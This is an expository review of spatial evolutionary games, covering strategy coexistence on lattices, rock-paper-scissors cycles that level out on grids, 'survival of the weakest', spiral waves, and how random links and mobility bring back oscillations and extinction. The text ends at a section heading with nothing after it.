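In *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, Lanchier (2015) treats positive payoffs as birth rates and negative ones as death rates, which gives the replicator equation in a well-mixed population. Strategies coexist over a smaller range of payoffs on the lattice than in a well-mixed population. For example, suppose strategy A earns 0.8 against itself and 3 against B, while B earns 1 against A and 0 against itself. A well-mixed population settles at about 94 percent A, but on a lattice where each player has eight neighbours, one of the paper's theorems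 implies that B dies out.

The two strategies can still coexist on a square lattice. Lanchier proved this for cases in which both strategies earn very low, similar payoffs against themselves. On a line where players have only two neighbours, the strategies cannot coexist except at special payoff values.

The theorems also cover games in which a well-mixed population has two stable outcomes. If a strategy earns enough against itself, it wins on the lattice from any positive starting share. In *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, Evilsizor and Lanchier (2015) proved the same for a version of death-birth updating and found a smaller region of coexistence than in the replicator equation. An infinite lattice always contains a favourable cluster at the start, but a small lattice may not, so a rare strategy can still fail there.

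For payoffs between these extremes, Lanchier's simulations suggest that the strategy with the larger advantage against its own kind wins. In the stag hunt above, a cooperator's payoff against cooperators is 0.35 higher than a defector's, while a defector's payoff against defectors is 0.65 higher than a cooperator's. Defection should therefore win under this rule, but that is a conjecture.

Foxall and Lanchier (2016), in *Evolutionary games on the lattice*, studied players who update one at a time by copying the neighbour with the highest payoff. For games with two stable outcomes in a well-mixed population, they found that either one strategy takes over or the lattice stops changing with both present. With eight neighbours, cooperators take over in the stag hunt if 7R + S > 8T. Here 7R + S is 6.35 and 8T is 5.2, so cooperators take over from any positive starting share, as the straight border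 suggested.

In the same game on a line, where each player has two neighbours, players stop changing strategy. Two adjacent defectors between long rows of cooperators each have one cooperating neighbour and earn 0.65. The cooperators beside them earn 1 − 0.65 = 0.35, so each defector copies the other and keeps defecting. Those cooperators copy their cooperating neighbours, who earn 2, and keep cooperating. Neither strategy can displace the other, although a well-mixed population would have ended up with only one.

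## Why rock-paper-scissors cycles level out on a grid

On a grid, a coordination game often ends with one strategy everywhere or with borders that no longer move. In rock-paper-scissors, the strategy on one side of every border beats the strategy on the other, and the winner can in turn lose to the third strategy. A large grid therefore never stops changing, but each strategy's frequency settles near one third.

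### The lattice model

Each step of the simplest model picks a random site and one of its four nearest neighbours. If the two sites hold different strategies, the winning strategy takes over the other site. Tainaka (1988), in *Lattice Model for the Lotka-Volterra System*, used this rule to study three competing species. Szabó and Fáth note that the rule is the limit of the Fermi rule as K approaches zero, provided each payoff comes from a single game between the two neighbours.

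Reichenbach and colleagues studied a finite mixed population that follows the same rule, except that both players come from anywhere in the population, so the two models differ only in who meets whom. In the mixed population, the frequencies of the strategies follow closed orbits until one strategy dies out by chance.

### From one site to the whole grid

Only paper can take over a site that holds rock. Only scissors can then replace paper, and only rock can replace scissors. The site repeats this cycle in the same order for as long as all three strategies survive. Only the timing is random, because a takeover requires the winning strategy to reach a neighbouring site and the program to pick that pair.

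The pair frequencies that Szabó and Fáth report imply that about 26 percent of neighbouring pairs hold different strategies, compared with 67 percent of random pairs in an evenly divided, well-mixed population. A Monte Carlo step picks as many pairs as there are sites, so a site on the lattice changes strategy on average about once every four steps and completes a full cycle in about 11. Very long waits are rare, because the share of sites that have kept their strategy since a given moment eventually falls by about 40 percent per step.

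Nearby sites tend to change at similar times because the same moving border passes over them. A patch of paper may advance into rock on one side while scissors advance into it on the other. Tainaka found that patches averaged 9.5 sites, with many sizes present at once. Single-site patches were typically remnants surrounded by the strategy that beats them, because a lone site surrounded by the strategy it beats would soon have grown.

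Szabó and Fáth describe a simulation in which every player starts with its own family name, and the winner of each takeover passes on its name. Rock, paper and scissors each keep about a third of the grid, but the share of families that still have a member falls roughly as ln(t)/t, so nearly all families eventually disappear.

Each strategy's total depends on the lengths of its borders. Rock gains sites where it touches scissors and loses sites where it touches paper, so its frequency stays constant on average if the two kinds of border are equally long. On a 400 × 400 lattice, the pair frequencies above imply about 14,000 takeovers of each kind per Monte Carlo step. Rock gains and loses about 14,000 sites, so its total barely changes despite 42,000 takeovers across the grid.

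The two kinds of border need not be equally long in any one place. One region may have more than one third rock while a distant one has less. Suppose that the correlation length is 10 sites, and that a strategy's frequency in a patch of 10 × 10 sites typically differs from one third by 0.3. A 400 × 400 grid holds 1,600 such patches. If they vary independently, most of the differences cancel, and the frequency on the whole grid typically differs from one third by only 0.3/√1,600 = 0.0075. If the frequency rose and fell together in all the patches, the difference would still be 0.3.

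This is a rough estimate, because real patches have no fixed boundaries. The actual correlation length of the basic model is also shorter, which makes the cancellation even more effective. Szabó and Fáth give a value of 2.8 sites, measured on lattices with sides of 4,000.

The cycle continues at every site and in every small region, and only the averages over a large area are in equilibrium.

Durrett and Levin (1998) showed this in *Spatial Aspects of Interspecific Competition* by observing the same 480 × 480 grid at three scales. In a window of 30 × 30 sites, the frequency of one species fluctuated wildly. In a window of 120 × 120, it rose and fell smoothly. On the whole grid, it became nearly constant after some early swings. With the assumed values above, the typical deviations would be 0.1, 0.025 and 0.006. An ecologist who surveyed only the middle-sized window would correctly report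 an oscillation but would be wrong to conclude that the whole population oscillates.

### How the balance restores itself

Cancellation keeps small deviations small, but it does not by itself explain how a population that starts far from one third reaches it. Tainaka started 50 × 50 grids from three patterns, two with equal shares of each species and one with shares of 90, 6 and 4 percent. Within 200 Monte Carlo steps, all three grids had similar fluctuations around one third, the same average patch size and the same total length of border. Szabó and Fáth show a run with a million players in which the frequencies spiral inwards from an uneven start.

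Suppose rock is much too common. In a mixed population, paper spreads everywhere at once, so the surplus of rock becomes an equally large surplus of paper, and then of scissors. On a grid, paper can spread only from the sites it already occupies, at about one site per Monte Carlo step. It reaches some rocks early and others only after scissors have replaced the paper that arrived first. The surplus of paper is therefore smaller than the surplus of rock was, and more spread out in time. The surplus of scissors that follows is smaller and more spread out still.

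Differences in timing between regions can considerably reduce the swing across the whole grid. Suppose the frequency of rock in each region rises and falls by 0.3, and the regions' timing follows a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is one sixth of a cycle, the frequency on the whole grid rises and falls by 0.17. If it is one third of a cycle, the swing shrinks to about 0.03.

Regions that are out of step also weaken each other's cycles where they meet. The product V of the three frequencies is constant on each closed orbit and larger on orbits closer to the centre. For example, two regions on the orbit with V = 0.024 could be half a cycle apart, one with 60 percent rock and 20 percent each of paper and scissors, and the other with 12.6 percent rock and 43.7 percent each of paper and scissors. If they mix equally, the mixture has about 36 percent rock and 32 percent each of paper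 and scissors, and V rises to 0.0368, almost its maximum of 0.0370.

Durrett and Levin prove a general version of this for frequencies that vary smoothly in space and spread by diffusion. As long as the frequencies differ from place to place, diffusion raises the average logarithm of V, or of the corresponding product when the rates are unequal. In their equations, this effect stops once the frequencies are the same everywhere, but on a grid, random takeovers keep creating new differences. Chance therefore helps keep a large grid balanced, even though it eventually eliminates strategies from a finite mixed population.

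Durrett and Levin also tested a model in which the mixed population is unstable. When an individual defeated a neighbour, it took over the site only a third of the time and otherwise left it empty. In a large mixed population, the frequencies then spiral outwards towards a heteroclinic cycle. Robert May and Warren Leonard, who described this behaviour in 1975, called it biological "nonsense", because a real population would lose two of its species after a few cycles. On a grid of 240 × 240 sites, however, the frequency of each species stayed between about 28 and 36 percent. The simulation shows that mixing between neighbouring regions can overcome the outward spiral as well as the swings themselves, although there is no proof that it always does.

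### Where coexistence fails

A small grid has too few independent regions for their fluctuations to cancel. On a grid of about 10 × 10 sites, one strategy soon dies out by chance, and whichever remaining strategy beats the other takes over. The probability of such an extinction falls very quickly as the grid gets larger.

A single row of players also loses strategies, and any finite row ends up with only one. Tainaka simulated a row of 40,000 sites and found that the number of patches kept falling. According to Szabó and Fáth, the average patch length eventually grows as t^(3/4), so patches become about 5.6 times as long whenever the elapsed time increases tenfold.

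Suppose that in a one-dimensional row, a patch of scissors lies between rock on its left and paper on its right. Rock advances into the scissors, and the scissors advance into the paper. If the first border happens to catch up with the second, the scissors disappear and rock and paper meet. Nothing replaces the lost patch, because a takeover in a row can move or remove a border but never create one. In two dimensions, an irregular border can curl around part of a patch and cut it off, which creates a new patch. The frequencies also level out in three dimensions.

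Stable coexistence does not require a regular grid. In *Stability and Evolution in Rock-paper-scissors Ecologies*, Mansfield (2006) modeled individuals living in continuous space instead of on fixed sites. The three species still coexisted stably when individuals interacted only with others nearby.

Space can preserve the competing species only if the competition is also cyclic. Durrett and Levin adapted their model from earlier simulations of five grass species that used measured invasion rates. One grass, *Agrostis*, had an advantage over each of the others, though only a slight one over *Holcus*. It invaded *Holcus* at a rate of 0.09, and *Holcus* invaded it at a rate of 0.08. Durrett and Levin proved that a species with even a slight advantage over every rival eventually takes over the whole grid, unless it dies out by chance early on. The proof assumes that all species disperse over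 the same range of distances.

### When one strategy is weaker

So far, all three strategies have taken over sites equally fast. Suppose instead that A beats B at rate kA, B beats C at rate kB, and C beats A at rate kC. If a, b and c are the strategy frequencies, the equations for a mixed population are

da/dt = a(kA b − kC c)

db/dt = b(kB c − kA a)

dc/dt = c(kC a − kB b)

For A's frequency to stay constant, its gains from B must equal its losses to C, so kA b = kC c. The second equation likewise requires kB c = kA a. Together they give

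a : b : c = kB : kC : kA

The equilibrium share of each strategy is thus proportional to the attack rate of its prey, the strategy it beats. Its own attack rate determines the share of its predator, the strategy that beats it. If A becomes weaker, it takes over fewer Bs. B becomes more common and takes over more Cs, so fewer Cs remain to attack A. The table shows four examples.

| kA | kB | kC | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
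|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 50% | 35% | 15% |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 22% | 33% | 44% |

In the second row, halving A's attack rate raises its share from 33 to 40 percent and cuts its predator's share to 20 percent. The third row uses the rates from Durrett and Levin's simulation at three scales. With those rates, the slowest invader makes up half the population at equilibrium.

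Frean and Abraham (2001) named this effect in *Rock-scissors-paper and the survival of the weakest*. They studied it with equations for a mixed population and with simulations of both a lattice and a finite population whose members can disperse over long distances. They concluded that the least competitive species can be expected to have the largest population. If the frequencies oscillate in a finite population, that species is also the least likely to die out.

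By the formula, the weakest strategy's predator always has the smallest share, and the weakest strategy is the most common only if its prey is the strongest of the three. In the last row of the table, B is the weakest strategy, but C is more common because C's prey, A, attacks fastest. These rates come from an example in Szolnoki, Mobilia and colleagues (2014), *Cyclic dominance in evolutionary games*. In its simulation of a mixed population of 200, A and C died out and B took over, although B was not the most common strategy at equilibrium.

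This happens because the rarest strategy is usually the first to die out. In this example, that is A, the only strategy that beats B. Once A is gone, only B and C remain, and B beats C. *The Law of the Weakest*, by Berr, Reichenbach and colleagues, describes the same outcome, in which the weakest species survives and the other two die out.

Frean and Abraham also considered how attack rates evolve. Within a species, faster attackers replace slower ones, but the species then becomes rarer. If A's attack rate doubles from 1 to 2 while the others stay at 1, its share falls from 33 to 25 percent and its predator's share rises to 50 percent. Frean and Abraham compare this to the tragedy of the commons, in which individuals who each pursue their own advantage ruin a shared resource. In this case, however, a species that becomes more competitive loses numbers instead of driving out the others, which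 helps maintain diversity.

A less aggressive species can be more common, so Mansfield tested whether selection favours restraint by preserving local communities whose members compete less. Mansfield measured the stability of communities in lattice simulations and found no evidence that selection between communities was responsible for restraint.

### Limits to the survival of the weakest

Avelino, de Oliveira and Trintin (2019), in *Predominance of the weakest species in Lotka-Volterra and May-Leonard implementations*, tested the rule on lattices of 1,000 × 1,000 sites, where neighbours could also swap places. They lowered one species' attack probability in small steps, from its normal value to 1 percent of that value. Each simulation started from the final configuration of the previous one, which avoided the large swings that follow a random start. The species' shares closely matched the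 formula for a well-mixed population. The weakest species was always the most common, although its prey had a similar share until the attack probability fell below about 60 percent of normal.

The closed orbits therefore describe a large lattice poorly, though the point at their centre can still be a good approximation of the lattice's equilibrium. In this model, changing the attack rates shifts that equilibrium but does not destroy it.

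The formula works less well if a successful attack leaves an empty site that a neighbour can fill later. For a well-mixed population with one weak species, it then predicts that the weak species is the most common and its predator and prey are equally rare. On the lattice, the predator was still the rarest, but the prey was slightly more common than the weak species when the weak species' attack probability was above about 60 percent of normal. Avelino and colleagues attribute the difference to the patterns that form on the lattice.

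Small grids can also reverse the "survival of the weakest" rule. In the version with empty sites, Avelino and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations for each grid size, with one species attacking half as often as the others. The weak species was the most likely sole survivor only on grids with sides longer than about 30 sites, or about 110 when individuals moved more. With eight neighbours instead of four, these minimums rose to about 70 and, with more movement, 370. On smaller grids, the early swings from a random start can eliminate species, and which species dies out first depends on the details of the model. An earlier study had questioned the rule after simulating this version of the game with eight neighbours on 50 × 50 grids for 250 generations. Avelino and colleagues showed that these grids were too small for the rule to apply.

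On a single row of sites, the rate at which two species swap places can determine which one survives. *Mobility and asymmetry effects* reports one set of simulations that varied only the swapping rate between A and B.

In these simulations, which *Mobility and asymmetry effects in one-dimensional rock-paper-scissors games* (2010) describes in full, A was the most likely survivor at swapping rates below about 0.23, B between 0.23 and 0.32, and C above that. The attack rates stayed the same throughout, so they alone could not have determined the survivor.

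In longer cycles, different species benefit when one species is stronger or weaker. Menezes and Barbalho (2025), in *Ambush strategy impacts species predominance and coexistence in rock-paper-scissors models*, simulated five species, each of which beats the next. Members of species 1 could move towards nearby prey or wait where they expected prey to arrive, while all the others moved at random. Species 3 became the most common when a minority of species 1 used these tactics, and species 4 did when a majority used them. Species 1 itself gained numbers only if its members did not approach prey until prey made up more than about 15 percent of their surroundings.

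Outside help can backfire in a similar way. Tainaka (1993), in *Paradoxical effect in a three-candidate voter model*, modelled an election in which supporters of candidate 1 convert neighbours who support 2, supporters of 2 convert those of 3, and supporters of 3 convert those of 1. News coverage then makes some supporters of candidate 3 switch directly to candidate 1. In a well-mixed population, the equations predict that candidates 1 and 3 gain equally at the expense of candidate 2. On a grid of 160 × 160 sites, candidate 3 gained support while candidate 1 lost it.

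The coverage first increases the pressure on candidate 2, whose supporters would otherwise convert those of candidate 3. Tainaka also found that candidate 2's remaining supporters formed tighter clusters, so fewer of them met supporters of other candidates. Candidate 2 disappeared when b, the rate of direct switching, rose above 0.41, whereas the equations for a mixed population put this threshold at b = 1. Once candidate 2 was gone, more coverage helped candidate 1, as expected without a cycle, and candidate 1 overtook candidate 3 at about b = 0.83.

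### Rotating spirals and rough borders

Three patches with different strategies can meet at a point. Suppose they are rock, paper and scissors, in clockwise order. Paper advances into rock, scissors into paper, and rock into scissors, so all three borders turn anticlockwise around the point. If the order is reversed, they turn clockwise. In both cases, the three strategies pass by players near the point in a regular sequence.

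The borders wind into spirals because all parts of a border advance at roughly the same speed, but the outer parts have farther to travel to complete a turn, so they fall behind. Each border that leaves one of these points ends at another point that turns in the opposite direction. As Szabó and Fáth explain, the points therefore appear and disappear in pairs. For example, when an island of rock meets an island of paper in an area of scissors, they create two points that turn in opposite directions.

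In the basic lattice model, these spirals are hard to see. A takeover depends only on the two sites involved, so nothing keeps the borders smooth. They develop bumps and overhangs, and pieces break off as islands. Even when a simulation starts with straight stripes or concentric rings, the pattern breaks up into random patches. Szabó, Szolnoki and Izsák conclude in *Rock-scissors-paper game on regular small-world networks* that the rotating points are still there, but the rough borders make them unrecognisable.

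One way to reveal the spirals is to make takeovers less likely when they lengthen a border. This acts like surface tension, which keeps the surface of a drop smooth. Szabó and Fáth show large, clear spirals in such a model, on a section of 500 × 500 sites. The losing strategy can also take over sometimes in this model, and a parameter ε sets how strongly the outcome favours the winner.

As ε approaches zero, the patches grow and three of them meet at fewer points. With surface tension, the number of these points is proportional to ε², so halving ε removes three quarters of them. Without surface tension, simulations suggest that the number is proportional to ε^(1/4), so halving ε removes only about 16 percent. The second exponent has no theoretical explanation yet, and it is difficult to measure because simulations at very small ε take so long to settle.

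Movement can also reveal spirals, because swapping places blurs the borders and makes small irregularities matter less. Du, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Modulating biodiversity through higher-order interactions and intraspecific competition in rock-paper-scissors dynamics*, simulated a version with empty sites on a 300 × 300 lattice. When the rate of swapping was 1.8 times the rate of attack, the species formed fragmented patches. At 18 times the rate of attack, spirals gradually developed from a random start. Each species' frequency stayed between about 25 and 35 percent in both cases, but much faster movement left only one species.

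Du and colleagues describe the swings in the spiral state as a limit cycle. The swings could also be noise, because wide spirals leave room for only a few independent regions on the lattice. Distinguishing between the two would require runs on larger lattices.

Large spirals can also take a long time to form. In Avelino and colleagues' simulation with empty sites and one weak species, which started from a random arrangement on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid, one species at a time filled most of the space at first. Separate regions containing all three species grew within this changing background and joined after roughly 1,000 generations, covering the grid with a network of spirals. *Uneven rock-paper-scissors models* (2019) likewise reports spiral waves that spread across the lattice when one species is weaker. However, coexistence becomes much less likely if the weaker species has less than about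 a third of the others' strength. If the grid is too small, a species may die out early, before different regions reach different stages of the cycle.

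## How random links and movement bring the oscillations back

Cycles level out on a grid because distant regions are out of phase, so connecting those regions should bring the oscillations back. Researchers have tested this by adding links between distant sites and by letting individuals move.

### Rewiring some of the links

Szabó and colleagues began with the basic lattice model, in which the winning strategy takes over a neighbouring site. They replaced a share Q of the links with random ones but kept four neighbours for every player. Their program cuts the link between two neighbours, A and B, and connects B to a randomly chosen player, C. Since C now has five neighbours, the program cuts C's link to one of its old neighbours, D, and connects D to another random player. It repeats this until enough links are random, then connects the last player to A.

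On grids with sides of 400 to 3,200 sites, the frequencies of the three strategies still each settled at one third when fewer than about 6.7 percent of the links were random. Above this threshold, the frequencies oscillated across the whole population in a limit cycle. At the threshold, about three quarters of the players had only their original neighbours.

Szabó and colleagues also tried temporary links. The grid stays intact, but each time the program picks a player and a neighbour, it has a probability P of replacing that neighbour with a random player.

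| Outcome | Permanent random links (share Q) | Temporary random links (probability P) |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies settle at one third | below 6.7% | below 2% |
| Limit cycle | above 6.7% | 2% to 17% |
| Swings grow until one strategy is left | does not occur | above 17% |
| All links random | limit cycle | closed orbits of a mixed population |

Temporary links probably have a stronger effect than permanent ones because they reach a different player each time. A permanent link always joins the same two players, so once one player's strategy has replaced the other's, the link has no effect until one of them changes strategy.

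More mixing does not always bring the game closer to the closed orbits of a well-mixed population. At P = 0.2, the swings grow until two strategies die out, but at P = 1 a very large population returns to its starting point after each cycle. A grid with some long-range contact can therefore lose strategies faster than a population with no spatial structure.

Szolnoki and colleagues write in their review that temporary links do not produce oscillations, which contradicts these simulations. They also describe a model in which a losing player can cut its link to the winner and connect to someone else. As players do this more often, steady frequencies give way to oscillations, then to a single strategy, and finally to steady frequencies again.

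### How distant regions get into step

Suppose one region is mostly paper and a distant one is mostly rock. On an ordinary grid, paper can enter the rock region only across its border. A random link lets paper take over a site in the middle of that region and spread from there. Rock cannot spread back along the link because it loses to paper. The link therefore moves the rock region forward in its cycle, towards the stage the paper region has already reached.

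With enough random links, every region faces attackers in roughly the same proportions as in the whole population. When paper is common overall, it attacks rock everywhere at once, as it would in a well-mixed population.

Random takeovers push the regions out of step again, and differences in the size of the local swings can do the same. *Global attractors and extinction dynamics of cyclically competing species* (Rulands, Zielinski and Frey, 2013) cites research on a two-species predator-prey model in which an oscillation's frequency depends on its amplitude. The closed orbits of rock-paper-scissors also have this property, since wider orbits take longer. Global oscillation presumably begins when the long-range links outweigh these effects.

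Szolnoki and Szabó, in *Phase transitions for rock-scissors-paper game on different networks*, found that oscillation always required a definite minimum share of random links. Short paths between players are therefore not enough to produce it, since even a tiny share of random links turns a large grid into a small-world network, where the average number of steps between two players grows only with the logarithm of the population.

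The share of random links needed to start oscillation depends mainly on the lattice's number of dimensions. Szolnoki and Szabó rewired six lattices and found a threshold of about 6.8 percent on all four two-dimensional lattices, only 1 percent on a three-dimensional cubic lattice, and 21 percent on a ladder, which is almost one-dimensional. An earlier study of an epidemic model had suggested that oscillation starts because rewiring breaks up triangles of mutual neighbours, but the four two-dimensional lattices had about the same threshold even though two have many triangles and two have none.

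Other systems can synchronise through contact between neighbours alone. *Behavior of Ising spins and ecological oscillators on dynamically rewired small-world networks* (2025) cites data from a pistachio orchard that suggest interactions between nearest neighbours can create order over long distances. The failure of neighbouring regions to synchronise thus comes from this game and its copying rule, not from grids in general.

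### Measuring the size of an oscillation

Szabó and colleagues represent the frequencies of rock, paper and scissors as a point in a triangle. Each corner represents a population with only one strategy, and the centre represents equal shares of all three. An oscillating population traces a loop, and the measure A is the area inside this loop divided by the area of the triangle. A is 0 if the frequencies settle and approaches 1 as the loop nears the edges. In a well-mixed population, an orbit starting from 60 percent rock and 20 percent each of paper and scissors has an A of about 0.30. Starting from 90, 5 and 5 percent gives about 0.90.

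This measure requires large populations. In a small one, random fluctuations also trace loops, which hide the point at which oscillation begins. Wide loops also risk extinction in a small population, because each strategy becomes very rare once per circuit. If a loop with A = 0.98 has the shape of a replicator orbit, each strategy falls to about 0.15 percent of the population. That is 240 players on a 400 × 400 grid, but only about 4 on a 50 × 50 grid, where chance could easily eliminate the strategy.

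The threshold at 17 percent temporary links is especially hard to measure. Near this threshold, the area outside the loop shrinks roughly as (0.17 − P)^3.3, so halving the distance to the threshold makes the area about ten times smaller. Strategies therefore become extremely rare well before P reaches the threshold. Szolnoki and Szabó found about the same exponent on other lattices and on a random graph, with up to ten million players.

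When all the permanent links are random, the network is a random regular graph. With four neighbours per player, A is 0.98 on this graph, compared with 0 on the square lattice. The frequencies on the lattice therefore level out because of its short-range structure, not because each player has few partners.

The number of neighbours still affects the size of the swings. On random regular graphs, A is 0.75 with three neighbours, and one strategy takes over with six. A mixed population that follows the same rule has no limit cycle, so having only three or four fixed neighbours can keep the swings within bounds without stopping them.

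### Letting individuals move

Moving individuals mix a population more gradually than random links, because they carry their strategies from site to site. Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock-paper-scissors games*, asked how much movement three competing species can withstand. They used a lattice version of May and Leonard's model, in which each site holds one individual or is empty. Three kinds of event can happen between neighbouring sites:

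- At rate σ, A kills B, B kills C, or C kills A, which leaves an empty site.
- At rate μ, an individual reproduces into an empty site.
- At rate ε, an individual swaps places with a neighbour or moves to an empty site.

If a, b and c are the shares of sites that the three species occupy, the equation for A in a large mixed population is

da/dt = a[μ(1 − a − b − c) − σc]

The equations for B and C have the same form. With σ = μ = 1, each species occupies a quarter of the sites at the coexistence point, and the remaining quarter are empty. This point is unstable. The growth rate derived by Rulands and colleagues implies that a small deviation grows about 38-fold in one circuit, which takes 29 time units. The population then approaches a heteroclinic cycle, so movement that mixes the grid thoroughly should soon leave only one species.

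### The critical mobility

Reichenbach and colleagues define mobility as M = 2ε/N, where N is the number of sites. If the side of the grid is the unit of length, M is proportional to the area an individual typically explores per unit of time. Mobility is therefore lower on a larger grid if individuals swap places at the same rate.

The simulations used grids from 20 × 20 to 200 × 200 sites, with 500 to 2,000 runs from random starts, and measured how often two species had died out after N units of time. As the grid grew, the probability of extinction fell towards zero for mobilities below about (4.5 ± 0.5) × 10⁻⁴ and rose towards one for mobilities above it.

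| Grid | Number of sites, N | Swapping rate ε at the critical mobility |
|---|---|---|
| 20 × 20 | 400 | 0.09 |
| 100 × 100 | 10,000 | 2.25 |
| 200 × 200 | 40,000 | 9 |
| 1,000 × 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 225 |

For any fixed swapping rate, all three species persist if the grid is large enough. With a swapping rate of 5, for example, two species would soon die out on a 100 × 100 grid, but all three would persist on a 200 × 200 grid.

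*Quantifying scale-free behaviors in Rock-Paper-Scissors Models as a function of Mobility* (2025) still uses the critical value of M as the upper limit for coexistence. But some researchers, including Du and colleagues, define M by ε = 2MN, which makes M a quarter as large for the same swapping rate. If 4.5 in 10,000 is the critical value under that definition, every swapping rate in the table would be four times as high.

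*Investigating Mobility in Spatial Biodiversity Models through Recurrence Quantification Analysis* (2025) instead measures mobility as the probability that an attempted event is a move, and gives a critical value of 0.998 on a grid with sides of 1,000 sites. This fits the higher rate, at which there are 900 attempted moves for each attempted killing and each attempted birth, so moves make up 900/902, or about 0.998, of all attempts. Because papers define swapping rates differently, their values can't always be compared directly.

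### Spirals that outgrow the grid

Below the critical mobility, the species form rotating spirals. Their wavelength, the distance between successive waves of the same species, is proportional to √M. The rates of killing and reproduction determine how long a species holds a site, and the typical distance an individual moving at random covers in that time is proportional to √M. Multiplying M by four therefore doubles the size of the pattern.

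In the simulations by Reichenbach and colleagues, the spirals' wavelength was 0.21 of the grid's side at a mobility of 3 × 10⁻⁵ and 0.65 at ten times that mobility, or about √10 times as long. The critical mobility corresponds to a wavelength of about 0.8. Above that mobility, the spirals no longer fit, the whole grid goes through the cycle together, and two species soon die out.

*Self-Organization of Mobile Populations in Cyclic Competition* (Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey, 2008) found that the cycle at a single site takes about 61 time units, however fast individuals move. Chance events create the differences from which the spirals grow, so a perfectly uniform population would stay uniform without them. When they occur, the population develops about one spiral centre for every two square wavelengths of area.

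For a rough comparison with real bacteria, Reichenbach and colleagues considered a Petri dish about 10 cm across. Treated as a square, it has an area of 10¹⁰ square micrometres, so the critical mobility corresponds to 4.5 million square micrometres per unit of time. At ten generations a day, one unit of time is 8,640 seconds, which gives about 520 square micrometres per second. *E. coli* swimming in very soft agar can explore more than 1,000 square micrometres per second, and firmer agar slows it considerably. An experiment could therefore test both sides of the threshold by varying the agar's firmness. In a dish half as wide, the critical value would be a quarter as large.

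### What stability means in a finite population

Chance eventually eliminates two species on any finite grid, so coexistence can be stable only in the sense that it lasts a very long time. Reichenbach and colleagues judge this by how the average time to extinction, T, grows with the number of sites, N, at fixed mobility M. They call coexistence stable if T grows faster than N, neutral if T is proportional to N, and unstable if T grows more slowly.

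The table shows what happens to T when a population grows from 10,000 to 40,000. The last row assumes pure exponential growth.

| Situation | Growth of T | Effect on T |
|---|---|---|
| May-Leonard model, well mixed | proportional to ln N | 15% longer |
| Closed orbits, well mixed | proportional to N | 4 times as long |
| Grid below the critical mobility | exponential in N | from 1,000 units of time to 10¹² |

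In a well-mixed population, the payoffs determine how extinction times grow, but on a grid, movement alone can change the growth from exponential to logarithmic. Rulands and colleagues report that the basic model without empty sites also has a mobility threshold below which extinction times grow exponentially. The spirals in this model are unstable, but correlations between nearby sites still preserve the three species.

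### Between spirals and full mixing

Rulands and colleagues found two mobility thresholds in the May-Leonard model instead of one. They simulated a grid of 60 × 60 sites with room for eight individuals at each site, and measured mobility by the diffusion constant D, which is ε/(2L²) on a grid with sides of L sites. When D was above about 0.0009, the whole grid oscillated, with one species at a time occupying most of it. Below that value, bands of the three species could follow one another across the grid. Spirals appeared only below about 0.00045.

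The geometry of the patterns explains both thresholds. Bands fit on the grid if their wavelength is no longer than its side. Spirals come in pairs that turn in opposite directions, with centres at least two thirds of a wavelength apart. On a grid with opposite edges joined, the centres can be at most half a side apart, so the wavelength can be at most three quarters of a side. This is close to the critical wavelength of 0.8 of a side that Reichenbach and colleagues measured.

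When bands cross the grid, the species' overall frequencies can oscillate in a limit cycle for a long time before any species dies out, so global oscillation does not always mean rapid extinction.

Slower movement does not always prolong coexistence either. As Rulands and colleagues lowered the mobility D, the average time to extinction jumped when bands first became possible, fell as the bands narrowed and became more fragile, and rose again once spirals appeared. At low mobility, the average time was proportional to 1/D², so halving D made coexistence last four times as long. Near the upper threshold, extinction times varied enormously between runs. Some runs lost species almost at once because the bands had formed in the wrong order and eliminated each other.

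A grid may also be too coarse to show spirals. *The Influence of Mobility Rate on Spiral Waves in Spatial Rock-Paper-Scissors Games* (Mobilia, Rucklidge and Szczesny, 2016) simulated a related model with rare mutations on 64 × 64 patches, each able to hold 1,024 individuals. With very slow movement, the predicted wavelength was one to three patches, and the simulation showed only irregular clumps. Spirals were visible at a wavelength of 32 patches, but at 48 they looked like straight bands.

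Without mutations, slow movement could also break up the outer arms of the spirals. The populations in each patch were too large for chance to be the cause. Coexistence therefore does not require clear spirals, and their absence does not show that individuals are moving too fast.

### What shifts the threshold

Reichenbach and colleagues found that the critical mobility is proportional to the reproduction rate when reproduction is much slower than killing, and levels off when reproduction is much faster. The critical wavelength stays at about 0.8 throughout. Szolnoki and colleagues report that faster killing shortens the spirals, so they fit on the grid at higher mobility.

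In Menezes and Barbalho's model, letting one species ambush its prey raised the probability of coexistence by up to 53 percent when individuals moved little.

Recent studies have added higher-order interactions, in which other individuals or resources nearby change how two competitors interact. In Du and colleagues' model, members of the same species also kill each other, at a rate that depends on the food around them. When nearby food reduced this killing more strongly, the spirals became shorter. Species nevertheless began to die out at lower mobility, which is surprising because shorter spirals should fit on the grid more easily.

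The reason may be that killing within a species itself protects coexistence. At a mobility of 1 in 10,000, extinction became less likely as Du and colleagues raised the basic rate of such killing. However, they also report a high risk of extinction when this rate is very low. This is hard to reconcile with the original model, where coexistence is stable at the same mobility without any killing within species.

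A fourth species that does not take part in the cycle can have a larger effect. In *Neutral species facilitate coexistence among cyclically competing species under birth and death* (2026), Lu, She and colleagues added a neutral species that takes up space and changes how fast its neighbours kill each other. The killing rate is exp(Kρ), where ρ is the neutral species' share of the surrounding sites. With K = −3, for example, the rate falls to 22 percent of normal when neutral individuals occupy half of these sites. Individuals of all four species can also die of natural causes.

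With K = −1, none of the three competitors died out at any mobility that Lu and colleagues tested. With K = −3, the probability of extinction rose to 0.49 at intermediate mobility, then fell again. With K = −5, extinction was certain over a wide intermediate range, but all three competitors survived at a mobility of 0.01, which is more than twenty times the usual critical value.

The neutral species has to be common enough to have this effect. In simulations where all species reproduced faster, Lu and colleagues compared two death rates for the neutral species. At the higher rate, it became scarce and the risk of extinction rose steadily with mobility, as in the original model. At the lower rate, the risk again peaked at intermediate mobility. This supports a role for the neutral species, but natural deaths also free up space for the competitors, which may account for part of the difference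 from the original model.

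## Optional participation and changing environments

In rock-paper-scissors, the rules determine which strategy beats which. A prisoner's dilemma has only two strategies, and in a well-mixed population everyone ends up defecting. But the strategy frequencies can cycle if players may stay out of the game, or if their choices change the payoffs. As in rock-paper-scissors, this cycle can vanish from the overall frequencies when players meet only their neighbours.

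### Players who stay out

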